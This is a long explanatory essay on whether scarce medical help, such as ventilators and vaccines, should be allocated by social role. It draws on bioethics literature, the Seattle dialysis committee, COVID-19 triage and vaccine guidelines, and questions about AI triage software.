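# Should AI systems weigh people differently by social role when allocating scarce help?

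## What it means to allocate scarce help by social role

Allocating scarce help by social role means moving people up or down the queue because of their job or another social function, such as raising children, as distinct from their medical condition. The question of whether to do this is most pressing in triage, the sorting of people into an order when not all of them can get help at once. Doctors and philosophers have argued about it for decades, and it now concerns artificial intelligence because software does some of the sorting.

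Suppose an epidemic has filled a hospital's intensive care unit, and two patients need the one free ventilator. Both are 45, and both have a 30% risk of dying in hospital even with the ventilator. One is an intensive care nurse who caught the infection on the ward, and the other is a bookkeeper. The hospital asks an AI system to rank them. The medical facts favor neither patient, so if the system ranks the nurse first, it does so because of her job. But ranking her first "because she is a nurse" can mean several different things.

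### Usefulness, repayment and worth

Allocating scarce help by social role can mean giving a nurse priority because the nurse, once well, will look after other patients. Bioethicists call the good that a person is expected to do for others if helped "instrumental value". *Who Should Receive Life Support During a Public Health Emergency?* (White, Katz and colleagues, 2009) defines it narrowly, as the ability to carry out a specific function that prevents a great many deaths or the breakdown of society. The argument for counting it is the "multiplier effect", in which each such worker who is saved goes on to save more people. This argument doesn't require believing that the nurse's life matters more than a bookkeeper's. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) also stresses that essential staff get priority for the sake of the people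 they will treat.

The claim then depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. If the nurse needs four months to recover and the epidemic ends in two, she has no more instrumental value in this emergency than the bookkeeper. White and colleagues expected a similar outcome for most people on ventilators in an influenza pandemic. They left the criterion out of their scheme but would add it if there were convincing evidence that it would save lives.

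Under reciprocity, society owes a nurse something because she has already taken a risk for other people, whether or not she ever works again. Persad and colleagues suggest that nurses whom a hospital requires to treat contagious patients could have such a claim, especially if they did not volunteer. Laboratory staff who make vaccines are a standard example of instrumental value, but Persad and colleagues think reciprocity fits them poorly because they run no serious risk and others could replace them. A nurse who qualified last week and has yet to meet a patient also has instrumental value without a claim to reciprocity, while a nurse whose lungs will never let her return to the ward can have that claim without being of instrumental value there.

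Social worth, which White and colleagues call "broad social value", is much wider than either. It is a judgement of a person's overall value to society, past and future. A system that weighed it would need to know far more than two job titles, for example whether the bookkeeper runs the local food bank or the nurse has a conviction for fraud. In *What if some patients are more “important” than others?*, Lavazza and Garasic (2022) take the idea to its extreme with hypothetical patients who include Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein, Charlie Chaplin and the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. They concede that there is no clear, measurable criterion for deciding who belongs on such a list.

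Not everyone keeps these terms apart. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* classifies past volunteer work as instrumental value, while Persad and colleagues would call it reciprocity. People who allocate care also mix these reasons. In *Ethical dilemmas in prioritizing patients for scarce radiotherapy resources*, an interview study, half of the participants said that social value did or should play a part. One physician admitted that he would choose a mother of five over a single man who drank and smoked heavily, even if her chance of cure were lower. Her children's dependence on her is an instrumental reason based on her social role as a parent, but counting the man's drinking and smoking against him seems more like a judgment of his character.

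### How much a role can count

Someone who has settled on a reason to consider social role must still decide how much weight to give it. A role can serve as a tie-breaker, which counts only when the main criteria rank two people equally. It can earn a person priority points, which adjust their score. Or it can define a priority tier, a group served before the next one regardless of individual differences.

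The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals that run out of intensive care beds, scores patients and gives priority to those with the lowest scores. A patient gets 1 point for a risk of dying in hospital below 25%, 2 points for a risk of 25% to 49%, 3 for 50% to 75% and 4 for anything higher. Patients whom doctors expect to die within a year from an end-stage condition get 4 more. The triage team then subtracts one point if the patient is a frontline essential worker and one if the patient lives in a highly disadvantaged neighbourhood. If two patients tie, the younger one goes first when the age gap is significant, and otherwise the team chooses at random.

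The table shows how each kind of rule treats the nurse and the bookkeeper, first as described and then with the nurse more gravely ill. The middle row is the Pittsburgh rule. The other two rules use the same medical score and differ from it only in the part a person's job plays in the decision.

| Rule | Both at 30% risk of death | Nurse 60%, bookkeeper 30% | Nurse 80%, bookkeeper 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
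| Role as tie-breaker | Nurse | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| One priority point for role | Nurse | Level, so chance decides | Bookkeeper |
| Role as priority tier | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |

When the two patients are equally sick, all three rules give the same answer. They differ on how much worse the nurse's chances can be before her job stops helping her. The Pittsburgh point is worth one band of risk, and the bands are wide. A nurse with a 49% risk of dying and a bookkeeper with a 26% risk both start on 2 points, so the deduction puts the nurse ahead. Without it, chance would decide. But the point is easy to match. The policy also counts grocery clerks, farm workers, cleaners and bus drivers as essential workers, so a bus driver in the other bed would get the same deduction. A bookkeeper from a poor enough neighbourhood would get it too.

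The University of Pittsburgh justifies the point by reciprocity, so the triage team never has to ask whether the nurse will be back at work in time. The same policy that rewards this role also lists perceptions of social worth among the factors that staff can tell families played no part in the decision.

Tiers are blunter than individual scores. Hospitals that prefer a simpler version of the Pittsburgh scheme can sort the scores into red, orange and yellow groups, and nobody in the orange group gets a bed until everyone in the red group has one. A deduction for someone's job then matters only if it moves them into a different group. Lowering a nurse's score from 4 to 3 moves her from orange to red, but lowering it from 3 to 2 changes nothing. These groups are based on the whole score, but a tier can also be based on the role itself, and the usual example is vaccination. White and colleagues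 cite the US National Vaccine Advisory Committee, whose plan for an influenza pandemic put vaccine makers and health workers first. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues wanted front-line health workers to go first for ventilators too. A tier is easier to accept for vaccines than for ventilators, because the people left waiting for a ventilator need it to breathe.

### The Seattle committee

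Doctors have long been wary of considering rank in triage. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) counts this rule as Larrey's most lasting contribution to medicine. But usefulness later became a criterion again. Persad and colleagues recount that in the 1940s an American committee gave the new drug penicillin to soldiers before civilians, and that one of its criteria was how fast a man could return to duty.

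Bioethicists keep coming back to a case from Seattle. Around 1960 Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine there, devised a plastic tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so that an artificial kidney could clean the blood twice a week for as long as the patient lived. Treatment cost $15,000 a year, and the hospital's trial had room for ten people. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described in *Life* magazine how it filled the places. Doctors first screened out the medically unsuitable, and on their advice the centre took no children and nobody over 45. Seven unpaid, anonymous citizens then chose among the rest: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon.

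The doctors gave the committee no guidelines, so it drew up its own list of factors, including marital status, number of dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation, and "past performance and future potential". Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories, so the dialogue is not a transcript, but she vouched for the dynamics of the debate. The committee had five candidates for two places. The banker opened by proposing to drop a woman from Walla Walla whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. The housewife pointed to the education of a chemist and an accountant. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would remarry more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and the churchgoing businessman, who had three.

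The members treated jobs, schooling and church attendance mostly as evidence of character and standing, rather than of instrumental value in the narrow sense. Nobody supposed that the chemist, if he lived, would save other kidney patients. The members also knew that this evidence was weak. The state official told Alexander that they were deciding "on a virtually intuitive basis". The surgeon had nearly voted to draw straws instead, and the banker worried about the day when two men would have the same job, income and number of children.

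The outcry was considerable. Persad and colleagues repeat one critic's jibe that a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys had better live somewhere else. White and colleagues say the anger helped push Congress in 1972 to pay for dialysis for everyone who needed it. Sanford notes in *What Scribner Wrought* that people have dated the birth of bioethics from the controversy.

Later planners have mostly avoided judging patients by social worth. White and colleagues rejected it in 2009 because a society with many moral outlooks has no agreed way to measure it, and because many people think it should not count even if it could be measured. The network that runs organ transplantation in the United States cites a broad consensus against counting certain social aspects of utility, partly on the ground that a person's worth is a matter of opinion or of luck. *Should We Reject Donated Organs on Moral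 Grounds* offers a fair reply to the point about luck, which is that a good prognosis is often luck too, and doctors still count it. The objection that worth is a matter of opinion is harder to dismiss after reading Alexander, since the seven committee members kept having to guess. It is weaker, though, against a rule that considers only whether someone works in intensive care.

### What the AI system is there to do

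In the hospital example, "an AI system ranks the patients" could describe three arrangements, depending on who decides how much the nurse's job should count.

Some systems only advise, estimating each patient's risk while a clinician sets the order. Most of the clinical evidence on AI triage concerns tools of this kind. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of AI and other digital triage. The machine-learning tools in those studies predict outcomes such as critical care, deterioration and hospital admission from vital signs, health records, previous use of health care and the notes that staff type when a patient arrives. Occupation is not among these inputs, and the tools are not built to score it. Hinson and colleagues followed one such system in real use at several sites, but without a control group, and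 Ashour and colleagues rate that study's risk of bias as serious.

These tools predict medical risk well. In four studies of adults in emergency departments, the pooled AUC was 0.874. This is the probability that the software gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who later needed critical care or deteriorated than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Such a tool should give the nurse and the bookkeeper much the same score, so the clinician would still have to choose between them. But if a triage nurse types "works in ICU" into the notes, a model that reads the notes could factor in the patient's job without anyone intending it. Basu similarly worries that software treats a patient's social identity, or her way of describing an illness, as a stand-in for medical need.

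In a second arrangement, the system applies a rule that people have set. Ashour and colleagues include an example by Çetin and colleagues (2023), a computerised decision-support system aligned to an existing triage scale. Software that calculated Pittsburgh scores would also fit this arrangement. It would take a point off for the nurse because a committee had written that rule, and anyone who objected would know to take the objection to the committee.

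The system can also decide by its own judgement, with no rule that sets how much a job counts. The model reads two descriptions and picks one, and its training determines how much weight the word "nurse" carries. The clearest example so far is an experiment, half of which is outside medicine. Agencies that house homeless people have more households than places, and for years many American communities ranked households with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which turns answers about a household's vulnerability into a score. Families, single adults and young people each get their own version, so parenthood already affects how an agency assesses a household.

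In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) gave such records from St. Louis, including those of 698 families, to three small LLMs (large language models, which are AI models trained on text that answer questions and, as agents, can carry out tasks). Each model compared two households at a time and chose which should come first. An algorithm then combined thousands of these choices into one ranking. The researchers did the same with emergency patients.

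The researchers checked whether each model's answers were consistent. Sometimes a model puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A, and no ranking can fit all three answers. A family's place in the queue would then depend partly on how the algorithm resolved the contradiction. The consistency score is 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of such loops and T_max is the largest number possible, so a model with no loops scores 1. The researchers also measured how closely two separate runs agreed. On all four datasets, the Llama model had the best consistency score and the Qwen model had the best agreement between runs.

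Neither check measures what the model is consistent about. Pokharel and colleagues point out that their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. A model that put every nurse ahead of every bookkeeper, however sick the bookkeeper was, could get a perfect score.

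## How COVID-19 guidelines ranked workers for ventilators and vaccines

In the spring of 2020, hospitals and governments had to decide quickly, and in writing, how much a nurse's job should count when rationing care. By early April, dozens of hospitals, states and ethicists had proposed rules for rationing ventilators. Norman Fost, who was chairing a committee to advise Wisconsin, described the rush in *Who Should Get the Last Ventilator?* (2020), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, thought it was the wrong time to raise the subject with the public.

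Most authorities gave a patient's job little or no weight in allocating ventilators, but almost all put health workers at or near the front of the line for vaccines. An AI system that had to follow an official rule on social role would have to take it from guidelines like these, which disagree with each other more than one might expect.

### Pittsburgh's two versions

The one-point rule for essential workers dates from April 2021. The University of Pittsburgh had issued a looser version on 3 April 2020, which advised hospitals to favour people whose work was vital to the public health response. Hospitals could either subtract an unspecified number of points from these workers' scores or use their jobs to break ties.

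A hospital that chose the tie-breaker would look at age first, in bands of 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75 and over 75. The nurse and the bookkeeper are both 45, so they share a band and the nurse would go first. But a bookkeeper of 40 would go before a nurse of 41, because the bookkeeper would be in a younger band.

The university also required any hospital that favoured its front-line doctors to do the same for front-line nurses, respiratory therapists and the staff who disinfect the rooms. This was presumably meant to stop the people who write such policies from favouring only their own profession.

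Under the 2020 version, people qualified if their work was vital. The 2021 version also required that the work expose them to infection, because the university now justified the priority as something owed to workers for the risk they took. An epidemiologist who ran a county's contact tracing from home would have qualified only under the 2020 version.

The University of Pittsburgh gave another reason in 2021 for favouring front-line workers in triage. Those who caught COVID-19 were disproportionately from racial and ethnic minorities, so giving them priority should narrow the racial gap in deaths. This reason uses a person's job as a rough sign of disadvantage, rather than relying on instrumental value or reciprocity. The same policy already had a separate deduction for people from poor neighbourhoods.

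Some details don't fit the stated reason well. The scoring covers every critically ill patient, whatever the illness, so a bus driver hurt in a car crash gets the same one-point deduction as one who caught the virus from a passenger. The university also describes the scores as running from 1 to 8, so it is unclear how the deduction affects a worker who starts at 1. If 1 is the lowest possible score, the workers with the best chances gain nothing from their jobs.

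The policy lets a family appeal a first decision about a ventilator only over a mistake in the score or in the use of a tie-breaker. The bookkeeper's relatives could ask the triage team to recalculate the score, but they could not argue that a nurse should not get a point.

Suresh, in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a news item from Pittsburgh's own hospital system, wrote that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Pittsburgh policy or were about to. The Critical Care Society of Southern Africa also hurriedly based its guidelines on Pittsburgh's, according to *Prioritising 'already-scarce' intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*. Hospitals could adapt the text, though, so those that adopted it may have given different weight to a patient's job. *Winning the Lottery*, a simulation study that compares six American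 protocols, lists Pittsburgh's own medical centre as considering health worker or first responder status only to break ties.

### American hospitals and states

The best count of hospital policies comes from a 2020 survey by Armand Antommaria and colleagues. They asked members of the Association of Bioethics Program Directors, who run academic bioethics programmes, for their hospitals' ventilator policies. More than half of the hospitals had no policy yet, and the researchers analysed 26 different ones.

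*Mistrust and inconsistency during COVID-19*, by Cheung and Parent, reports that ten of the 26 hospital policies gave preference to health workers. Five cited reciprocity, four cited the worker's usefulness in the emergency, one cited both, and two gave no substantive reason. These figures total ten only if the policy citing both reasons is also included in the five and the four. Even the hospitals that agreed on the preference therefore had no majority view of the reason for it. Many hospitals shared their policies only in confidence, so their patients could not have looked up the rule.

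State governments were more reluctant than hospitals. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, searched for public guidelines from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and found usable ones for adults in 26 states. As of May 2020, only five of those states gave any priority to workers:

- Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania favoured health workers and other key workers in the initial ranking. Illinois did so without recommending any scoring tool, so it is hard to see what the priority would have adjusted.
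- Colorado and Oklahoma used a person's job only to break ties. Colorado limited this to health workers and first responders with a part in the COVID-19 response. Oklahoma named essential personnel and also people who had put themselves in harm's way, which sounds more like reciprocity.

Other tie-breakers were more common. Six states, including Colorado and Oklahoma, favoured younger patients. Five states (Indiana, Kansas, Maryland, Michigan and Washington) used order of arrival, in some cases as an alternative to a lottery. In the initial ranking, four states favoured pregnant patients and three favoured workers.

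The nurse and the bookkeeper are both 45 and tie on medical grounds. A program that followed Colorado's guideline would pick the nurse. In Washington it would pick whoever came in first, and in New York it would draw lots. Massachusetts broke ties by age, which would leave these two still tied. The nurse's job could therefore decide the outcome in one state and have no effect in another, even if the software were otherwise identical.

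The count also went out of date quickly. Piscitello and colleagues found no priority for workers in California, but *Winning the Lottery* lists worker priority among the factors in California's protocol. Guidance for the University of California's hospitals names emergency medical technicians, police officers, firefighters and clinical health workers, according to *Simulating crisis triage*. The Pennsylvania guidance in the same paper first bases priority on instrumental value, then extends it to everyone in an essential job with a high risk of infection. This group is much larger, and the argument about saving other patients does not obviously apply to everyone in it.

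None of the 26 states had a law requiring hospitals to use its guideline, and none described a plan to check whether hospitals followed it.

### What the public consultations had recommended

Before COVID-19, New York, Minnesota and Maryland had each worked for years on how to allocate scarce medical resources, and had asked the public about it. Chen, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who will receive the last ventilator* that all three projects considered giving health workers priority for ventilators, but none recommended it. Mary Faith Marshall, one of the paper's four writers, had also worked on the Minnesota report, so this is partly a participant's account.

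New York published draft ventilator guidelines in 2007 and a revision in 2015. Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, explain that the state wanted the revision to reflect the public's values as well as better clinical data. It held 13 focus groups in 2011. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, which wrote the *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), included a rabbi, the Catholic archdiocese's delegate for health care and several lawyers. Its membership was a little like the Seattle committee's, but it wrote a general rule and never met a candidate.

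The task force objected to giving essential workers priority mostly because of their numbers. According to Piscitello and colleagues' summary, the group could include hospital staff, firefighters and police officers, and prioritising so many people would leave too few ventilators for everyone else. This objection is strongest when essential workers get their own priority tier. Using their status only to break ties would take far fewer ventilators from other people, but New York chose a lottery for ties instead.

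The Minnesota Department of Health hired ethicists from two research centres to develop recommendations for a severe influenza pandemic. The ethicists set up a community panel, groups of experts and a series of public forums, and about 600 residents took part. *For the Good of Us All* (Vawter, Garrett and colleagues, 2010) presents the recommendations.

Lee Daugherty Biddison, a critical care doctor, led the consultations in Maryland. The University of Pittsburgh credits her with the public engagement behind its own 2020 policy and cites her findings as support for favouring the young. Maryland's planners decided against a priority for workers, while Pittsburgh's planners drew on the same line of research and included one, so public consultation evidently does not settle by itself whether workers should get priority.

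Most people who wrote triage protocols in 2020 had no time to consult anybody. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and Bouthillier, 2023) found that public consultations mostly came afterwards, when authorities wanted to make existing rules more legitimate.

The three older projects recommended giving health workers priority for vaccines but opposed giving the same workers priority for ventilators. Their planners therefore can't have opposed the ventilator priority because they believed jobs should never count.

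### Guidelines outside the United States

Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, analysed 21 intensive care guidelines from 13 countries, excluding the United States. They report that all but one body prohibited the use of "social value or worth". But in their table, only about a dozen guidelines explicitly reject social value or social criteria in general, and the rest seem not to mention the subject.

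The exception was the Spanish Society of Intensive Care Medicine and Coronary Units, which told doctors to "take into account the social value of the ill person". But Aquino and colleagues also list its document among those that advise against social criteria. A doctor consulting it about the nurse could have found support for either choice.

Guidelines could ban judgments of social worth and still let doctors consider social roles. The Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society allowed doctors to consider relevant professional responsibilities. Ireland's Department of Health rejected social worth as a criterion but allowed consideration of health workers and others who were "essential to managing the pandemic". Five of the 21 guidelines also let doctors consider whether a patient cares for someone else, and the Australian and New Zealand society suggested giving adults who do so priority.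 That could help a parent of small children as much as a nurse. Few American discussions of worker priority mention carers, although carers' claim to priority also rests on what other people would lose if they died.

Other authorities opposed giving workers priority. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences ruled out social usefulness, lotteries and order of arrival as criteria. In the *Israeli Position Paper*, Israel's joint commission on triage accepted only medical grounds and said that no triage decision should count as a judgement on the value of a life. According to Canadian guidance quoted in *Simulating crisis triage*, a critically ill health worker is unlikely to return in time to help, and judgements of instrumental value can easily become judgements of social worth.

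Germany went furthest by putting its rule into law. After a complaint by people with disabilities and serious illnesses, its Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2021 that parliament had failed to protect them from disadvantage if doctors had to ration intensive care. Parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which took effect in December 2022. When an infectious disease made intensive care scarce, doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival. Two experienced specialists had to agree on the decision, and they could not take treatment away from a patient who still needed it to give it to someone with better chances.

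The German statute allows only one criterion, so it rules out occupation, even though its list of forbidden grounds does not mention occupation and the legislators were thinking of disability and age. A German doctor would have broken the law by following a program that gave nurses an extra point, or even one that used their job only to break a tie.

The law lasted less than three years. The Constitutional Court declared the triage rules void in a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published that November. Intensive care and emergency doctors had brought the case, and the court agreed that the rules interfered with their freedom to practise their profession. It also held that the federal parliament had no power to make such rules. The constitution lets parliament legislate against dangerous infectious diseases, but the court thought that allocating beds during an epidemic was a separate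 matter for the German states. It did not rule that doctors may consider a patient's job, or that short-term survival was the wrong criterion. The ruling removed a ban without replacing it, and the duty to protect people with disabilities remains.

### How often hospitals used the ventilator rules

As far as anyone has documented, hospitals almost never used a patient's job to decide who got a ventilator. Cheung and Parent note that American hospitals narrowly avoided triage in the first wave, and in June 2021 Chen and colleagues still thought that hospitals had put few, if any, triage policies into practice. Idaho declared crisis standards of care statewide that September. Such a declaration permits rationing, but it does not show that any patient gained or lost a ventilator because of their job.

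During the first wave, a committee at a hospital in Alcorcón, near Madrid, chose which patients should get advanced life support. *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* (Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues, 2022) describes its patients. Intensive care units also ran out of capacity in parts of Italy, France and the United States. But there is no record of how often the extra point for workers changed who got a bed, whether triage teams could tell who was entitled to it, or how other patients' families reacted. The vaccine rules, by contrast, were applied by governments to hundreds of millions of people.

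### Vaccines

In December 2020, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sorted Americans into priority tiers for COVID-19 vaccines. Phase 1a covered about 21 million health care personnel and 3 million residents of long-term care facilities. Health care personnel included everyone, paid or unpaid, whose work in a health care setting might expose them to the virus, so a hospital porter had the same priority as a surgeon.

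Phase 1b combined about 19 million people aged 75 or older with about 30 million "frontline essential workers". The committee used this term for people in essential sectors who had to work on site and close to others. It listed police officers, firefighters, prison officers, teachers, child care workers, and people who worked in farming, food production, factories, grocery shops, public transport and the postal service. Phase 1c added people aged 65 to 74, younger adults with high-risk medical conditions, and the remaining essential workers, for example in finance, energy, construction, law and the media.

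These priority tiers placed some workers ahead of people at greater risk of death. A healthy 25-year-old teacher came in phase 1b and a retired 74-year-old teacher in phase 1c, although the older one was far more likely to die if infected. The committee accepted this because it aimed both to prevent illness and death and to keep society functioning. It also cited the virus's heavy toll on the minority groups who do much of the essential work.

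ACIP could only make recommendations, and the states set their own priorities. Before the end of December, Florida and Texas moved everyone aged 65 or older ahead of most essential workers.

In October 2020, a committee of the US National Academies published a framework for vaccine allocation. It put high-risk health workers and first responders first, including cleaners and other support staff if they faced the same exposure. People with serious medical conditions and older people in shared accommodation came next. Teachers and other critical workers in high-risk settings came in the second phase, along with the rest of the older population. The committee weighed each group's risk of catching the virus, dying from it, passing it on, and harming society by falling ill. A job could raise a group's priority on three of these four criteria without anyone judging what the workers deserved.

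The World Health Organization's expert group on immunisation, SAGE, wrote a roadmap that ranked groups for vaccination according to a country's vaccine supply and how widely the virus was spreading. Where it was spreading widely, health workers at high risk of infection came first, and older people followed when there was enough vaccine. Some teachers came in the second stage, and most other essential workers came in the third, once a country had doses for more than a fifth of its people. In a country with no cases, border staff moved up to the first stage because they might be exposed to the first imported infection.

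SAGE gave three reasons for putting health workers first. Their work is essential to everyone else, they run a high risk of catching the virus and perhaps of spreading it, and they have accepted danger for other people's sake. Official documents rarely include both instrumental value, the first reason, and reciprocity, the third. For a vaccine, these two reasons mostly apply to the same people, so SAGE did not have to choose between them.

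The United Kingdom stopped ranking people by job much sooner. Its Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) put care home residents and their carers first, followed by a second group of front-line health and social care workers and everyone aged 80 or older. It prioritised the workers because they were exposed to the virus, could infect vulnerable patients, and were needed to keep services running. The committee based the other seven groups in the first phase on age and medical risk.

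In February 2021 the committee had to decide who should come next, when there was a strong public case for police officers, teachers and shop workers. Instead of ranking these jobs, it continued by age: people in their forties, then their thirties, then everyone else over 18. Age was still the best predictor of who would end up in hospital, even among people in exposed jobs. The committee also thought that vaccinating quickly would save more people than ordering them more finely. The health service had everyone's date of birth but no reliable record of their occupations, so sorting by job would have slowed the programme down. This objection about records is practical rather than moral, and it would be weaker in a country with good occupational records, or for software that could look them up in a second.

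*Prioritizing health care workers and first responders* (Thorsteinsdottir and Madsen, 2021) describes two Nordic countries that at first refused to put even health workers at the front of the vaccine queue. The official pages it cites suggest that these were Norway and Denmark. Their governments argued that the people most likely to die should come first, and some officials called priority for health workers unethical. In 2021, Danish hospital directors warned on the public broadcaster that the health service could collapse unless more staff got the vaccine, and both countries revised their approach.

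The table sets out the main rules. Oklahoma stands for the states that used work to break ties.

| Resource | Body | Strength of the role rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilators | University of Pittsburgh, April 2020 | Priority points or tie-breaker, as each hospital chose | The work is vital to the public health response |
| Ventilators | University of Pittsburgh, April 2021 | One priority point | Reciprocity, and a smaller racial gap in deaths |
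| Ventilators | Oklahoma | Tie-breaker | The person is essential or went into harm's way |
| Ventilators | New York State Task Force on Life and the Law | None | The group is so large that others would lose access |
| Intensive care | Germany, 2022 to 2025 | None, by law | Only short-term survival may count |
| Vaccines | ACIP | Priority tiers for health workers (1a), front-line workers (1b) and other essential workers (1c) | Preventing deaths while keeping society functioning |
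| Vaccines | National Academies | First tier for high-risk health workers and first responders | Exposure, and the harm to others if they fall ill |
| Vaccines | WHO SAGE | First tier for high-risk health workers | Essential service, exposure and reciprocity |
| Vaccines | JCVI, first phase | Top two of nine tiers for care home staff and front-line health and care workers | Exposure, danger to patients and protection of services |
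| Vaccines | JCVI, second phase | None | Age predicts risk better, and ranking jobs would cause delay |
| Vaccines | Norway and Denmark, at first | No top priority for health workers | Those most likely to die come first |

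## The case for giving some workers priority

Writers on both sides of the debate often cite *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, which Emanuel, Persad and colleagues published in March 2020, as American hospitals prepared for the first wave of COVID-19. They expected hospitals to run short of trained staff before they ran short of ventilators. The United States had about 62,000 full-featured ventilators, 98,000 simpler ones and at least 10,000 more in a national stockpile. But its community hospitals employed about 76,000 respiratory therapists, the specialists who help run the machines. Split across three shifts a day, with one therapist for every four patients as California law requires, they could look after at most about 100,000 patients. Tens of thousands of ventilators would have gone unused for lack of staff, and each therapist who fell ill would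 have left a few more unused.

Emanuel and colleagues found that earlier proposals for rationing agreed on four values: getting the most benefit from scarce resources, treating people equally, giving priority to the worst off, and "promoting and rewarding instrumental value". They argue that no single value is enough. In a pandemic they put benefit first, meaning saving the most lives and then the most years of life. They would draw lots among patients with similar prospects, because serving whoever arrives first favours people who live near a hospital.

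Their second recommendation is that tests, protective equipment, intensive care beds, ventilators, treatments and vaccines should go first to front-line health workers, others who care for the sick, and those who keep critical infrastructure running. These workers should have priority "not because they are somehow more worthy" but because the response to the pandemic depends on them. If doctors and nurses are out of action, more patients will die, whatever their illness.

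The recommendation applies particularly to workers who have a high risk of infection and whose training makes them hard to replace. Giving a worker priority does little for patients if she is unlikely to fall ill or if a colleague can take over her shift the next day. An intensive care nurse meets both conditions, while her hospital's chief executive may well meet neither. Persad and du Toit observe in *The Case for Valuing Non-Health and Indirect Benefits* that many chief executives are productive but inessential, since someone else could step into the job with little lasting loss.

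Giving priority to workers who are hard to replace also helps keep it from going to people who are merely important. Emanuel and colleagues warn against putting the wealthy, the famous or the politically powerful ahead of first responders and medical staff. They say this had already happened with coronavirus tests, and that such abuses would undermine trust in the scheme.

"Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19" acknowledges that a health worker who needs a ventilator may not return to work. It adds that priority recognises the danger health workers accepted to save others, and that it may discourage absenteeism. Usefulness can still matter for some patients who need a ventilator. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor who goes into anaphylactic shock from an allergy gets priority over any COVID-19 patient who is not a front-line health worker. The example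 is meant to show that the same rules should cover every illness. It also supports the argument from usefulness, because a doctor who survives anaphylaxis may be back on the ward within days, whereas a nurse with severe viral pneumonia may be away for months.

The article is less clear about how much a role should count. "Should go first" suggests a priority tier, but Emanuel and colleagues also call maximising benefits the most important value. The two conflict whenever the nurse is much less likely to survive than the bookkeeper. Rhodes objected in *Pandemic Justice* that the four values are inconsistent with each other, and cases like this one lend her some support. Emanuel and colleagues expected people to weigh the values differently and left the weights to a fair and open procedure. That is reasonable for a journal article, but it leaves a programmer without specific weights to use.

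### Saving people who will save others

The multiplier effect is easiest to see in a hypothetical case. *Are Indirect Benefits Relevant to Health Care Allocation Decisions?* (du Toit and Millum, 2016) describes two patients with the same fatal illness and one dose of the cure. The patients are alike in every relevant way, except that one is a surgeon who will save five other people if he lives. Giving the surgeon the dose saves six people instead of one.

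Wang (2025), in *On value compatibility*, recalls that during the Second World War soldiers with venereal disease got scarce penicillin ahead of soldiers with battle wounds, because this would put more men back at the front. Nobody had to think the men with venereal disease were braver or better. But putting more men at the front is not the same as saving more lives, so the example shows only that people have ranked patients by usefulness without ranking them by merit.

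The argument works better for vaccines than for ventilators because a nurse who gets a vaccine is still working, so nobody has to predict whether she will recover. Giubilini, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2021), in *Queue questions*, also point out that the people a country most wants to protect may not be the people it should vaccinate first. Suppose a vaccine works poorly in old people but stops younger people from passing on the virus. If doses are scarce, vaccinating carers first may be the best way to protect care home residents. The carers would get priority because of their role, but only in order to protect the residents.

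All this assumes that benefits to third parties should count. The philosophers Frances Kamm and Dan Brock have argued for ignoring such benefits or giving them less weight. One of Kamm's objections draws on Immanuel Kant's principle against treating people merely as a means. On this view, giving the surgeon the dose denies it to the other patient because he is of no use to anyone else.

du Toit and Millum reply with the example of a sweatshop owner who gives his workers a break only because they then sew more clothes. He treats them merely as means, since their comfort counts for nothing with him. A triage rule can instead count each patient's own survival in full and then add the survival of anyone who depends on that patient. The patient who loses has still had his interests counted.

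Du Toit and Millum also argue that ignoring third parties is unfair. In one case, two patients, C and D, have the same illness and the same chances, but D has a sick child, E, who will die without D's care. The decision affects whether three people live, and a rule that counts only the patients gives E's life no weight. In a second case, E needs the drug too. C needs the whole dose, while D and E need half each. Du Toit and Millum think any complaint C has when the drug goes to D and E is the same complaint C has in the first case, so it can't be about E benefiting indirectly.

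This is a good reply to anyone who would save D and E in the half-dose case, but it will not persuade someone who would toss a coin there too. The child's rescue is also certain in the example, whereas a nurse saves other lives only if she recovers, returns to the ward and treats patients who would otherwise have died.

Another objection is that favouring useful people further benefits those who are already advantaged. If employed patients go first, people who have lost their jobs also miss out on treatment as a result. Du Toit and Millum accept that this can happen but deny that it always does. For example, a surgeon given priority might be competing with a millionaire on holiday. In rehabilitation after road accidents, counting lost work would favour manual labourers over better-paid office workers, because a physical disability keeps labourers off work for longer. Persad and du Toit add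 that the people who benefit indirectly may be disadvantaged themselves, as many of a nurse's future patients could be.

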